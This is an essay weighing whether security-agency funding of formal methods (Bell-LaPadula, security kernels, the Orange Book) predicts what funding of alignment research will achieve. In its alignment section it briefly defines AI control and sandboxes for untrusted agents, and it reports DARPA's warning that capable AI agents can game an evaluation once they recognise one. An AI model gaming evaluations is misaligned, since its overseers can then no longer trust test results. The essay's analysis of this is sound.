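# Security-agency funding of formal methods as a precedent for alignment funding

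## Formal methods, mission assurance and the argument from precedent

Formal methods are techniques for describing a computer system mathematically and proving that it has stated properties, rather than only testing it. US defence and intelligence agencies have paid for research on them since the late 1960s. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, date the US military's distinctive concern with computer security to that decade, when time-sharing let many people use one machine at once. The effort continued with the Orange Book, the Defense Department's security standard of the 1980s, and HACMS, a 2010s programme that put verified software aboard a helicopter. In 2026 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and two civilian partners launched AI Forge, a university research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, which DARPA also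 justifies by the needs of military missions.

The results of the old funding may therefore help predict what the new funding will achieve. How well the comparison holds depends partly on what a proof about software is, which one line of code is enough to show.

### Testing a line of code and proving it

Binary search is the standard way to find an entry in a sorted list: look at the middle entry, throw away the half that cannot contain the target, and repeat. The program keeps two numbers, low and high, which mark the ends of the stretch still to search, and finds the middle with the line

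mid = (low + high) / 2

rounding down. To test the line, a programmer tries some values. With 0 and 10 it gives 5; with 3 and 4 it gives 3. Each test settles one case.

To prove something about the line, the programmer first has to state a property, for example that whenever 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the result satisfies low ≤ mid ≤ high, so that the search never looks outside its own stretch. Adding low to both sides of low ≤ high gives 2·low ≤ low + high, and adding high gives low + high ≤ 2·high. Halving both inequalities shows that the average lies between low and high, and rounding down cannot push it below low, because low is a whole number. This proof covers every pair at once. Ordinary 32-bit numbers allow about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ such pairs, which would take about 73 years to test at a billion per second.

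The line is nonetheless wrong. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) recounts how Jon Bentley proved a binary search with this flaw correct, and tested it, in the textbook *Programming Pearls*. Bloch had written the same flaw into the standard Java library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The proof applies to whole numbers, which have no upper limit, but a Java integer stops at 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, and then wraps round to negative values. If a list has 1.5 billion entries and the target lies in the upper half, then on the second step low is 750,000,000 and high is 1,499,999,999. Their sum exceeds the limit, so the machine stores it as a negative number, and mid comes out as −1,022,483,648. The list has no such position, so the program crashes.

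One repair is to write low + (high − low) / 2, which never computes the large sum low + high. In *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, Erkok checks both versions with an automatic proof tool that models 32-bit arithmetic as the machine performs it. The tool finds a failing case for the old line (low and high both at the maximum, which gives −1) and proves the new one correct. The logic of the original proof was sound, but it rested on a wrong assumption about the machine's arithmetic. Bloch concludes that programmers have to test a program as well as prove it.

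### What a proof leaves out

Murray and van Oorschot (2018) argue in *BP* that a proof is a deductive argument about a formal model of a system, so it cannot by itself establish anything about the system that people install and run. A claim that the real system is secure is inductive, and observation can overturn it.

The specification, the exact statement of what the system must and must not do, can be wrong or too weak. The property proved above is too weak, for example, because the line mid = low satisfies it but could make a search of a billion entries take as many as a billion steps instead of about thirty. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) gives a worse example. If the specification requires a service to read a line of input and execute it, engineers can obtain excellent evidence that the service executes whatever anyone sends it, but no evidence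 about whether it should do so.

Hardware can also violate the model's assumptions. Most models assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In a row-hammer attack, as Murray and van Oorschot explain, the attacker changes cells without writing to them, so the system is open to attack even though the proof remains valid.

It also matters which level of the system a proof covers. A design proof shows that a specification satisfies a security model, which defines mathematically what "secure" means for the system, but it does not cover the running code. A code proof shows that the program satisfies its specification. The code proof of seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system, which runs with full privileges), covers the source code and, on some processors, the binary instructions. Even so, *What the Proofs Assume* lists several things that seL4's developers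 take on trust: about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines that start the system up, hardware that works as documented, and attached devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The confidentiality proof does not cover secrets that leak through timing, and the proofs' guarantee no longer holds if a cosmic ray flips a bit.

The developers reasonably regard the list as a strength, since a sceptic can examine a few named assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. There is some evidence that failures occur in the parts that the proofs don't cover. Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with randomly generated programs, found 325 bugs in compilers for the C language. It found a few in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) notes that those few were in an unverified part of the compiler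 and in the model of the hardware. According to the National Academies, nobody had found a bug in the verified parts as of 2025.

### Assurance and the two agencies

Assurance is evidence that a system does what its makers claim, as distinct from the features it offers. For a password prompt, which is a feature, assurance would be grounds for believing that nobody can get round it. The part of a system that needs such evidence is its trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the system to be secure. On an ordinary server that includes the hardware, the firmware and the operating system, which is far too much to verify, so designers who want proofs try to make the trusted computing base small.

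Mission assurance, in the sense that matters for research funding, is justified confidence that a system will perform in a military or intelligence mission, including under attack. NIST's *mission assurance* entry, which takes its wording from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3020.40* (2016), defines the term more broadly, as a process for keeping critical capabilities and assets working in any conditions. Software is one of many things this definition covers, along with personnel, facilities and supply chains.

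The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence, secures military communications and produces the codes that protect US weapons systems, according to its *Mission & Combat Support* page. The NSA (2019) called its Research Directorate the largest in-house research organisation in the intelligence community.

The Defense Department created DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The agency's purpose is to "create and prevent technological surprise", and it reports an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026. It runs no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), it pays companies, universities and others under contract, generally for three to five years, which is about long enough to learn whether an idea is feasible. The NSA can in principle keep its own researchers on a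 problem for as long as its missions require, but DARPA has to hand its results on. People in the field call this passage of research into products or fielded systems "transition".

### Alignment, interpretability and AI control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend, and also the research on how to do so. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes two ways alignment can fail. In goal misspecification, the training objective does not capture what people wanted, which is the problem of a wrong specification again in another setting. In goal misgeneralisation, a capability that worked during training fails badly in a situation new to the system.

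Interpretability is research on what happens inside an AI model and why it behaves as it does. AI control means keeping an AI system within authorised bounds even if nobody can trust its aims. DARPA defines control more broadly, as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which covers much of alignment. The narrower sense fits DARPA's plans for sandboxes, closed environments whose designers assume that the AI agent inside may not be trustworthy.

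### The five premises

Parts of the argument from precedent are already in circulation. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* calls formal methods "a proven solution" and ties them to the success of missions. In its AI Forge report DARPA argues that industry neglects the AI problems that matter most to national security, because they have no immediate commercial payoff. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, presents the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. None of the three compares the two fields directly. Spelled out, the comparison needs five premises:

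1. Agencies funded formal methods because their missions needed assurance.
2. The work produced systems that met the need.
3. The agencies' money caused foundational progress that would otherwise have come later or not at all.
4. Agencies now fund alignment and interpretability for the same reason.
5. Alignment and interpretability resemble formal methods in the respects that mattered.

The conclusion is that security-agency money will probably bring foundational progress in alignment, and AI systems that missions can rely on.

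This is an argument by analogy. Two cases share some features and one of them had a certain outcome, so the other probably will too. The argument is inductive in Murray and van Oorschot's sense because all five premises could be true and the conclusion still false, which could not happen with the proof about low and high. Its strength depends on whether the shared features produced the outcome and on the number of precedents, which here is one.

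A single precedent can mislead if somebody chose it because it succeeded. The Congressional Research Service credits DARPA funding with contributions to stealth and the internet, but also lists research into telepathy for espionage, a "mechanical elephant" for the jungles of Vietnam, and a hypersonic vehicle lost nine minutes into a planned thirty-minute flight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency backs thirty fields, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. Somebody looking for an encouraging precedent would almost certainly find one, even though a thirty-first field would still have only a one-in-ten chance of success.

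The answer also depends on when the precedent is judged. According to the National Academies, industry began to use formal methods only towards the end of the 1980s and made limited use of them through the 1990s. An observer in 1995 would have drawn a gloomier lesson than one in 2017, after the helicopter project. It can also be hard to tell from the outside whether a sponsor's money produced promising results or whether the sponsor started paying only after they appeared.

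Records showing that something other than mission need drove the spending would count against premise 1. MacKenzie and Pottinger discuss a bureaucratic turf war, and money that an office spends to keep a rival out is poor evidence of what missions required. Premise 2 fails if the verified systems stayed in the laboratory, where they met no mission need, or if they went into service and attackers got in by exploiting an assumption in the proofs.

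Premise 3 is the hardest to check because nobody can rerun the 1970s without the grants, so the useful evidence is mostly about when and where research progressed. The premise is weaker if researchers published a central result before the agencies' money arrived, or if a group elsewhere reached it on civilian funds, and stronger if work stalled whenever the agencies withdrew.

Premise 4 can be tested by comparing what the agencies say with what their contracts pay for. DARPA also describes AI Forge as a way to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. If adoption turned out to be the main aim and assurance a means to it, "the same reason" would be a stretch.

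Premise 5 requires knowing which features of formal methods made the funding worthwhile, and whether alignment shares them. One candidate is that people could write down exactly what a kernel must do. Another is that a computer could check the finished proof, so the sponsor did not have to trust the people who wrote it. The premise would be doubtful if alignment researchers could offer nothing that served the same purpose. DARPA warns that capable AI agents can game an evaluation once they learn that they are in one, a difficulty that did not arise in testing compilers with Csmith.

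## How a military need became a mathematical problem

The need behind premise 1 arose with time-sharing. On earlier batch systems, operators ran one person's program at a time, so an agency could protect its secrets by locking the machine in a vault and clearing it between jobs. Time-sharing put many users' programs and data into the same memory at once. The users sat at terminals in other rooms or buildings, and only the operating system kept their programs and data separate.

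In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner describes two Air Force organisations that wanted more from these machines than the manufacturers could offer. The Military Airlift Command ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service, but occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 it wanted to handle both kinds of mission on one computer that people without security clearances could also use. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data. Both were asking for multilevel security, in which one machine holds information of several classifications and serves users with different clearances.

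Commercial systems guarded against accidents. Several stopped a faulty program from writing over another user's memory, but not from reading it. Bernard Peters of the NSA told a conference in 1967 that programs "must be considered to be hostile" and that classified work needed protection against reading as much as against writing. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, he expected a properly designed operating system to cost perhaps 10 per cent more than a minimal one, which proved far too optimistic.

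### The Ware and Anderson reports

In October 1967 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, set up a task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation. It did so partly because a contractor had proposed selling commercial users time on a mainframe that was also processing a classified aircraft project, and the department found that it had no policy on the matter. In its classified 1970 report, the task force concluded that existing technology could not provide what the Airlift Command wanted, a secure system open to uncleared users, and that ordinary commercial software would not contain the necessary controls. Roger Schell, an Air Force major who had just finished a doctorate in computer science, complained that the task force had listed the problems but offered almost no solutions.

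Schell worked at the Electronic Systems Division, the Air Force office responsible for developing new computer systems. His commanding officer pressed him to get expert support for his plans, and in 1972 Schell assembled a panel. The consultant James P. Anderson wrote up its findings. Lipner, who sat on the panel, says it included NSA staff partly so that its results would carry an implied endorsement from the intelligence agencies.

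Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, put the cost of insecure computers to the Air Force at about $100 million a year. To avoid mixing classifications, commands bought separate machines, ran classified jobs at night with the terminals disconnected, or cleared every user to the level of the most secret file. The panel started from the $342 million a year that the Air Force spent on data-processing staff and equipment and added $5 million for physical security, which makes $347 million. It guessed that the workarounds raised the cost of an average system by 40 per cent. If so, secure machines would have done the same work for 347 / 1.4, or about $248 million, and the difference is $99 million. (A footnote in the report describes the 40 per cent as a share of the total, which would give $139 million, so the published figure makes sense only as a mark-up.)

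The panel weighed this loss against an $8 million, six-year programme to build a prototype of a secure system. The complete plan, which also covered encryption equipment, interim repairs and exploratory research, came to about $30 million.

The estimate of $100 million a year did not hold up well. Anderson (1976), in *Computer Security Requirements*, acknowledged that people had questioned it because only part of it rested on hard data, and made a new estimate from the Air Force's inventory of computers. The new total was roughly $3.3 million a year, made up of about $900,000 for dedicated machines, $2.25 million for time lost in switching machines between classifications, and $148,000 for extra clearances. He called this a lower bound and said the total would be many times higher if it included items such as the protection of terminals and communication lines. The gap still matters, because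 a prototype that removed the whole loss would pay for itself in a month at $100 million a year but would take about two and a half years at $3.3 million. The $30 million plan would take about nine years at the lower figure, so it might be a sensible investment but would hardly be urgent.

The panel members also had an interest in the answer, since they included people from the MITRE Corporation, Case Western Reserve University and the System Development Corporation, all of which received defence money for work on secure systems during the 1970s. But the underlying requirement came from staff officers at ten Air Force commands, who had described their plans to a separate working group. Seven of those commands wanted online multilevel operation. This is good evidence for premise 1, though much of the need was to save money. Commands could keep secrets without any new mathematics by paying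 for enough separate computers, but they could then no longer share data quickly between those computers.

### Why break-ins made proof look necessary

The Air Force hired red teams, then known as tiger teams, to attack its own systems. As of 1972, Anderson reported, no known tiger team had failed. The panel estimated what it would cost to secure one type of system to various standards, and what a malicious user would then have to spend to break in:

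| Approach | Cost to the Air Force | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign from scratch | $10 million | blocked |

The second row came from experience. After a successful attack on one large system, programmers made more than 250 changes to it over six months, which took 10 to 15 person-years of work. A new team then broke in with less than a week's work. The Defense Intelligence Agency had a similar disappointment with DIAOLS, which it hoped to use for several classifications at once. Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* quotes an official account of the 1971–72 tests, in which the attackers ended up controlling the machine from a distant terminal.

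Even a failed attack would have settled little, since the system might have had no flaws or the team might not have been clever enough to find one. The panel wrote that after such a failure, all anyone could say was that the system's security was unknown. The binary search example showed the same weakness in testing, and an opponent makes it worse by looking for the untested case.

MIT developed Multics, a time-sharing system, with security as an explicit goal, and its designers believed that a sound architecture and careful coding would make it secure. Then Schell and his colleague Paul Karger broke into it, and a 1973 audit at MIT for a single kind of mistake found at least eight exploitable flaws. Van Vleck, a Multics developer, writes that the team then realized it needed a convincing proof as well as tests.

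The break-ins were strong evidence that patching did not work, but they were not evidence that proof would work. Nobody had yet built a system of the kind in the last row of the table, so "blocked" described only what people hoped such a system would do. That hope had a source outside the military. By 1972, many academic computer scientists were working on program proofs as one response to the general unreliability of software.

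### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, states the task bluntly: where users of different clearances write programs for a shared machine, somebody has to prove that the machine can withstand attack. Proving that about a whole operating system was out of the question. The panel therefore adopted Schell's idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to read, write or run something against a list of what that user may do. It had to meet three conditions:

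- no user can tamper with it;
- no program can bypass it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

In Honeywell's GCOS III operating system, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed input or output, the operating system carried it out with the memory check switched off, which broke the second condition. GCOS III also had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

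The software part of a reference monitor is the security kernel. MITRE built a demonstration kernel for the Air Force, with about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, to run on the PDP-11/45, a small computer. If the kernel works correctly, the rest of the software can be faulty or even hostile without leaking secrets, so only the kernel needs a proof. A small kernel also needs only a few programmers, which makes it easier to guard against a spy among them.

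### The Bell–LaPadula model

Proving that a computer is secure requires a specification of what "secure" means, and nobody had written one. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) explains that a rigorous study of computer security has to begin with a formal description of "secure". David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE wrote the most influential description between 1972 and 1976, with Air Force money. Their *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) borrowed from general systems theory and treated a computer as a collection of states that change in response to requests.

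A subject is a user, or a program acting for one. An object is a file or something else that holds information. Number the classifications so that Unclassified is 0, Confidential is 1, Secret is 2 and Top Secret is 3, and write L(s) and L(o) for the levels of a subject and an object. In simplified form, the two main rules are:

- **No read up:** s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- **No write down:** s may write to o only if L(o) ≥ L(s).

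Bell and LaPadula called the first two rules the simple security property and the *-property, pronounced "star property". A third rule required that a table of permissions also allow each access, to reflect the military principle that people see only what they need to know.

Suppose a user with a Secret clearance, so that L(s) = 2, tries to open three files:

| File | Level | May the user read it? | May the user write to it? |
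|---|---|---|---|
| Flight timetable | Confidential (1) | yes, 2 ≥ 1 | no, 1 < 2 |
| Cargo manifest | Secret (2) | yes, 2 ≥ 2 | yes, 2 ≥ 2 |
| War plan | Top Secret (3) | no, 2 < 3 | yes, 3 ≥ 2 |

No read up is the ordinary rule for paper documents. No write down is needed because the military can't trust every program a person runs the way it trusts the person. Someone with a Secret clearance has to be able to write a Confidential memo, and on paper the military trusts them not to copy secrets into it. But a text editor that an enemy has tampered with could edit the cargo manifest correctly while also copying it into an unclassified file. Daniel Edwards, an NSA member of the Anderson panel, called such a program a Trojan horse. No read up doesn't stop it, since it never reads anything above the user's clearance, but no write down does, because copying the manifest into an unclassified file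 would require 0 ≥ 2.

Taken together, the rules mean that if a subject reads file a and writes to file b, then L(a) ≤ L(s) ≤ L(b). Information can stay at its level or move up, and no chain of programs can bring it down again. (The published version of the *-property is a little more flexible. It compares the files that a subject has open at the same time, so a Secret user with only Confidential files open can still write the memo.)

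Bell and LaPadula also proved the Basic Security Theorem. If a system starts in a state that obeys the rules, and every operation leads from one such state to another, then every state the system reaches obeys them. The proof is by induction. The starting state is secure, so the state after one operation is secure, and so on for each later operation. This was useful in practice because a verifier could check each kind of operation once and ignore the order in which users might call them. A kernel with 20 subroutines would need roughly 20 such checks. Schell told an Air Force audience in 1979 that a kernel design of this kind was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never thought of.

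### Where the model failed

Even ordinary printing conflicts with the *-property. The print spooler, the program that manages printing, has to read Top Secret documents, so its level must be 3. It also has to put Confidential documents in the queue for a Confidential printer, which the *-property allows only if 1 ≥ 3. The spooler can comply only if every classification has its own printing system from end to end.

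The designers responded by exempting certain programs, which they called trusted subjects. Programs for backing up files and connecting to networks needed exemptions too. Each exempt program joined the trusted computing base, so the small kernel was no longer the only thing that needed a proof. Somebody also had to prove separately that each of these programs would never mix information of different levels, even under attack.

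Covert channels were harder to deal with. Most systems lock a file while one user is reading it, so that another can't change it. Suppose a Trojan horse with Top Secret access and an accomplice with no clearance can both open the same unclassified file. To send a 1, the Trojan horse opens the file for reading, which the "no read up" rule permits. The accomplice tries to write to the file, and the system refuses. To send a 0, the Trojan horse leaves the file alone and the accomplice's attempt succeeds. No forbidden read or write has taken place. The lock is not a file and nobody meant it to store information, so the model normally leaves it out.

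If each attempt takes a tenth of a second (an invented but modest speed), the channel carries 10 bits per second. A page of 2,000 characters at 8 bits each is 16,000 bits and takes about 27 minutes. A 128-bit encryption key takes 13 seconds and may be more valuable than the page. Interference from other users only slows the leak. If it flips one bit in ten at random, the capacity per attempt is 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With suitable error-correcting codes, the accomplices can still reliably send about 5 bits per second.

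Programs can also signal through timing, for example by keeping the processor busy until an agreed moment. Closing all such channels would have meant giving up much of the sharing that made the machines useful. The team that built a security kernel for IBM's System/370 settled for limiting the channels to "acceptable bandwidths".

John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory attacked the Bell-LaPadula definition of security. He imagined a machine, System Z, that responds to any request by lowering every file to the lowest level and giving everybody access to everything. An uncleared user can then read the war plan, and the model allows this because the user's level and the plan's new level are both 0. System Z starts in a state that the model defines as secure, and every operation leads to another such state, so the Basic Security Theorem applies to it. *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem"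 of Bell and LaPadula* concludes that the theorem gives no reason to prefer their model, since it can also be proved for models that are obviously insecure. *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean 1987) goes further and argues that no definition of a secure system can be adequate if it refers only to secure states.

Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replied that McLean had confused two meanings of the word. The model defined "security" as three properties, and Bell and LaPadula had said openly that the everyday idea included more. Such a model is an abstraction, like Newton's theory of gravity, which is useful within its range even though it leaves out nuclear forces. Lowering classifications can also be legitimate, since an organisation may want to declassify its files. A designer who wants to rule out System Z can add tranquillity, a principle Bell and LaPadula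 described in 1973, under which levels do not change while the system runs.

Bell's defence partly succeeds, because adding tranquillity does exclude System Z. But tranquillity restricts how one state may follow another, so in relying on it Bell seems to concede McLean's main point that looking at states one by one is not enough. The need for this repair also shows how much the claim "penetration-proof" had depended on the choice of definition. Bell remained confident in the model's larger achievement, and maintains in *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model* (2005) that the security principles it identified still hold.

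### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI International, a research institute in California, proposed a more general definition in 1982. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. The definition does not mention files or levels of access.

Call the group with secrets High and the group without clearances Low. Let w be any sequence of commands from both groups, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with all of High's commands deleted. The system is secure if, for every w,

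what Low sees after w = what Low sees after purge(w).

The file lock fails this test. If High opens the file and Low then tries to write to it, the system refuses Low's request. Without High's command, the system accepts the same request. Low sees a difference, so information has flowed from High to Low, even though the lock was never supposed to hold any.

System Z also fails this definition. Suppose High writes a war plan to a file, Low makes a request, which lowers every classification, and Low then reads the file. Low sees the plan, but would see an empty file if High's commands were deleted. The definition catches the leak because it compares whole histories, whereas Bell and LaPadula's rules apply to one state at a time. A proof covers leaks through the clock only if the specification includes the clock in "what Low sees".

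Because the definition is so general, it forbids a lot of useful behaviour. A device that encrypts Secret messages and sends them over a public line violates the definition even if no outsider can decipher them, because the encrypted text depends on the message. Honeywell first applied noninterference to a real system, a kernel called LOCK. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote a British critic who thought the new theory had worsened the conflict between security and usefulness.

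### Who paid, and what the money bought

The Air Force paid for the central ideas through Schell's office, which commissioned the Anderson panel, Bell and LaPadula's model, a similar model at Case Western, and MITRE's demonstration kernel. The office's motive fits premise 1 closely, since Schell was trying to meet requests from specific military commands.

ARPA, as DARPA was then called, is a more mixed case. It funded ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system from the late 1960s that was the first practical attempt to enforce multilevel security with a mathematical model. It also funded Multics, but according to Van Vleck its money did not push the design towards military features, because the agency's policy then was to improve computing in general. The Anderson panel complained that ARPA's projects addressed whatever interested the principal investigator. Later ARPA and Honeywell paid to add Bell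 and LaPadula's rules to Multics for the Pentagon's Data Services Center. Honeywell hoped to sell computers, and ARPA wanted to show that the military was adopting its research. Neither motive is quite the same as needing assurance for a mission.

The NSA funded work at SRI on the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS). Researchers with NSA grants for computer security could not name their sponsor publicly, so the published record probably understates the agency's role. In industry, IBM announced in the early 1970s that it would spend $40 million on computer security over five years. This was more than the Anderson panel's entire plan would have cost, although the panel believed that most of the money would go into improving an existing product.

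The Air Force's commitment did not last. Schell's largest project, Guardian, was to rebuild Multics around a security kernel, with money from the Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell. The privileged core of Multics had about 44,000 lines of code in 1974, and prototypes suggested that the team could halve it, but that the system would run noticeably slower. By 1976 the arrangements had collapsed. Lipner blames senior Air Force executives who believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that Schell's superiors did not see why their service should pay for a problem that the whole Defense Department shared, and that support in Congress weakened as a result. Van Vleck adds that the order to stop came from the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

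These explanations are compatible, and they complicate premise 1. The missions needed multilevel security as much in 1977 as in 1975, so the spending would not have stopped if need alone had controlled it. The programme lacked an office with both the need and the budget. Stephen Walker, who had moved from the NSA to run ARPA's computer security research, stepped in to keep projects going at several contractors. He was one official who had become convinced that the approach was at least plausible.

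Proof itself made slow progress. SRI's team worked on PSOS from 1973 and wrote a 400-page formal specification. The team put much more effort into a design proof, the kind that the Orange Book's class A1 later required, than into the code. In its final report in 1980, the team suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system".

At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), an ARPA-funded group took the opposite approach and tried to verify the low-level code of a kernel that would run the Unix operating system securely. The group verified 35 to 40 per cent of the kernel and never finished. The developers said they could have verified the rest with enough resources. That may have been true, but a partial proof gives little assurance of security, because an attacker needs only one flaw in the unverified code.

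Autodin II was the most important attempt to put the ideas into service. The Defense Department wanted a network that could carry several classifications of traffic, and in late 1976 it chose a team led by Western Union, which proposed a security kernel and formal verification. The department's request had not properly defined "kernel" or what a formal specification had to contain, and the parties went to court over the meaning of "formal specification". The System Development Corporation, which did part of the work, had found in its early projects that programmers could not understand the mathematics. When it brought in mathematicians, the programmers finished the code before the mathematicians finished the specification. The mathematicians then derived the specification from the code, so it could no longer serve as an independent standard for judging the code. Autodin II obtained its security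 certification two and a half years late. The department cancelled it in 1982, partly because of its cost and doubts that it would survive an attack, and chose a more conventional network with added encryption.

The model reached users without the proof. The Data Services Center installed six Multics machines, and two of them used Bell and LaPadula's rules to hold information of more than one classification. Everyone who used the classified machines had some clearance, which reduced the danger. Multics did not meet the Airlift Command's request for a machine that uncleared people could use safely.

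### The choice of secrecy

Bell and LaPadula's rules protect only confidentiality because they grew out of the sponsor's regulations. Bell describes the "no read up" rule as the direct analogue of published military rules on access to classified documents. The armed forces already had a system of levels and clearances that was precise enough to turn into inequalities, but they had no equally precise rules for deciding who could change a maintenance record.

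In the table of three files, the user with a Secret clearance cannot read the war plan but may write to it, and the two inequalities place no limit on what that user writes. A rule to protect the plan from tampering would have to reverse the secrecy rule for writing, and allow a subject to write to a file only if the subject's rank was at least as high as the file's. MITRE worked on such models of integrity in the 1970s, and the PSOS team included one alongside the rules on secrecy, but integrity never received as much attention as secrecy.

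The Air Force knew of the danger. Anderson based his 1976 study on two threats: an enemy might steal classified data, or might corrupt data to keep part of the force out of action long enough to destroy it. The second is a direct attack on the mission, and an enemy could carry it out without learning any secrets. Premise 1 is too broad as stated, because the Air Force mostly bought research on keeping secrets in the 1970s, and secrecy is only one part of what a mission needs.

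## The Orange Book and the demand for certified proof

Premise 2 is that work of this kind produced systems that met the need. By the late 1970s ARPA was paying for at least four secure operating systems, but none of the four had an obvious route into use. Lipner points out that government research contractors were building them, and such firms did not sell or maintain computers for a wide market. Honeywell did, but it had given its kernel to the division that handled government contracts.

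Stephen Walker, who moved from ARPA to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, changed the approach. The Defense Department would publish security criteria, manufacturers would build products to meet them as part of their normal business, and a government centre would grade the products. Manufacturers disliked this less than building to government specifications. The department could hope to buy secure machines at commercial prices if enough other customers wanted the same security.

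Walker wanted a civilian body, the National Bureau of Standards, to house the centre, because the NSA was used to dictating designs to its suppliers in secret. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe his meeting in August 1980 with the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, who pounded his desk and said he would go to the President to prevent this plan. Inman then offered to house the centre inside the NSA, a compromise he had already worked out privately with Walker's superior. The centre opened there in 1981, with Roger Schell as deputy director. The NSA's interest in grading computers evidently came partly from fear of a rival, as well as from the needs of its missions.

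### The classes

The centre issued its first public draft in a blue cover in May 1982 and the finished criteria in an orange cover in August 1983. The Department of Defense (1985) reissued the criteria as a formal standard in December 1985. Class D was for products that failed to reach any higher class. The table lists the other six classes, with the systems that Schell or the 1982 draft named as likely candidates. Its requirements follow the official summary in the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991).

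| Class | Main requirement | Likely candidate in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | users can protect their files from other users' accidents | Unix |
| C2 | individual logins, and a record of who did what | add-on packages for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | classification labels, with rules that users cannot override | a modified GCOS III |
| B2 | a formal security model, and attention to covert channels | the Pentagon's Multics |
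| B3 | a full reference monitor, small enough to analyse | the Multics that Guardian would have produced |
| A1 | the same features as B3, plus a design proof | SCOMP, Honeywell's kernel, and three others |

Class A1 added only assurance to class B3, so a user would notice no difference between the two. Developers of an A1 system had to prove its design with a verification tool that the centre had approved.

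The centre expected manufacturers to begin at C2 and move up. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" and thought the interesting work would happen at B2 and above. The final text left out the list of candidates, so evaluators could later interpret the requirements without reference to any real system.

### Why the top class stopped at the design

Early plans went further than a design proof. In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of MITRE sketched a scale on which level 4 required a design proof, level 5 a code proof, and level 6 verified hardware and an analysis of the compiled machine code. In his memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Orange Book contributor Schaefer describes level 6 as unachievable at the time. The drafts of the Orange Book kept a class A2, "Verified Implementation", which called for a code proof and a development team with security clearances. The published version reduced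 it to a speculative section on what might lie "beyond A1".

Walker had said in 1980 that the spread of trusted systems depended more on progress in verification than on anything else, and he made verification his main investment in technology. Progress was slow, and one of the few early successes was the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines that researchers verified with the University of Texas's Gypsy tool. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite a 1987 estimate, based on that project, that a highly trained specialist could verify 2 to 6 lines of code per working day, and fewer than 200 people had the training.

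Assuming 250 working days in a year, a code proof takes one person-year for every 500 lines at the slow rate, or every 1,500 at the fast one. SCOMP's kernel had about 10,000 lines, and the trusted software outside it had about 10,000 more. The kernel that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) wrote for its VAX computers had almost 50,000 statements, which the table treats as lines.

| Program | Lines | Person-years at 6 lines a day | Person-years at 2 lines a day |
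|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted Packet Interface | 4,000 | 3 | 8 |
| SCOMP kernel | 10,000 | 7 | 20 |
| SCOMP kernel and other trusted software | 20,000 | 13 | 40 |
| VAX kernel | 50,000 | 33 | 100 |

These figures are probably too low for the larger programs, since they assume a constant cost per line even though the parts of a larger program interact in more ways. Even so, the money required doesn't look prohibitive. By comparison, the failed attempt to patch one system before 1972 took 10 to 15 person-years.

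People and time were scarcer. At the slow rate, proving the VAX kernel would have occupied half of all qualified specialists for a year. A team of ten would have needed three to ten years, while manufacturers typically took three to six years to develop and release a product. Any change to the code in the meantime would have meant redoing part of the proof.

A proof of the source code would also have left the compiler unverified. The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) warned that people have many opportunities to subvert a system unless someone also examines the code the machine actually runs. The verification tools and compilers would have had to be correct too, and nobody could yet ensure that.

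Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, whose theorem prover had been the main tool in SRI's early proofs, wrote in 1985 that a program for which only the design had been verified was "unworthy of trust" until somebody showed that the running program implemented the design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another independently wrote the specification for the proof. They called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" and called the Defense Department's standards "nonsense" for allowing it.

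Peter Neumann, who had worked on PSOS at SRI, defended design proof on practical grounds. He argued that by the time anyone had proved and evaluated a complete system, its manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead, and that a code proof was irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He saw proof mainly as a way to find flaws, and believed that finding them in the design brought the quickest benefits.

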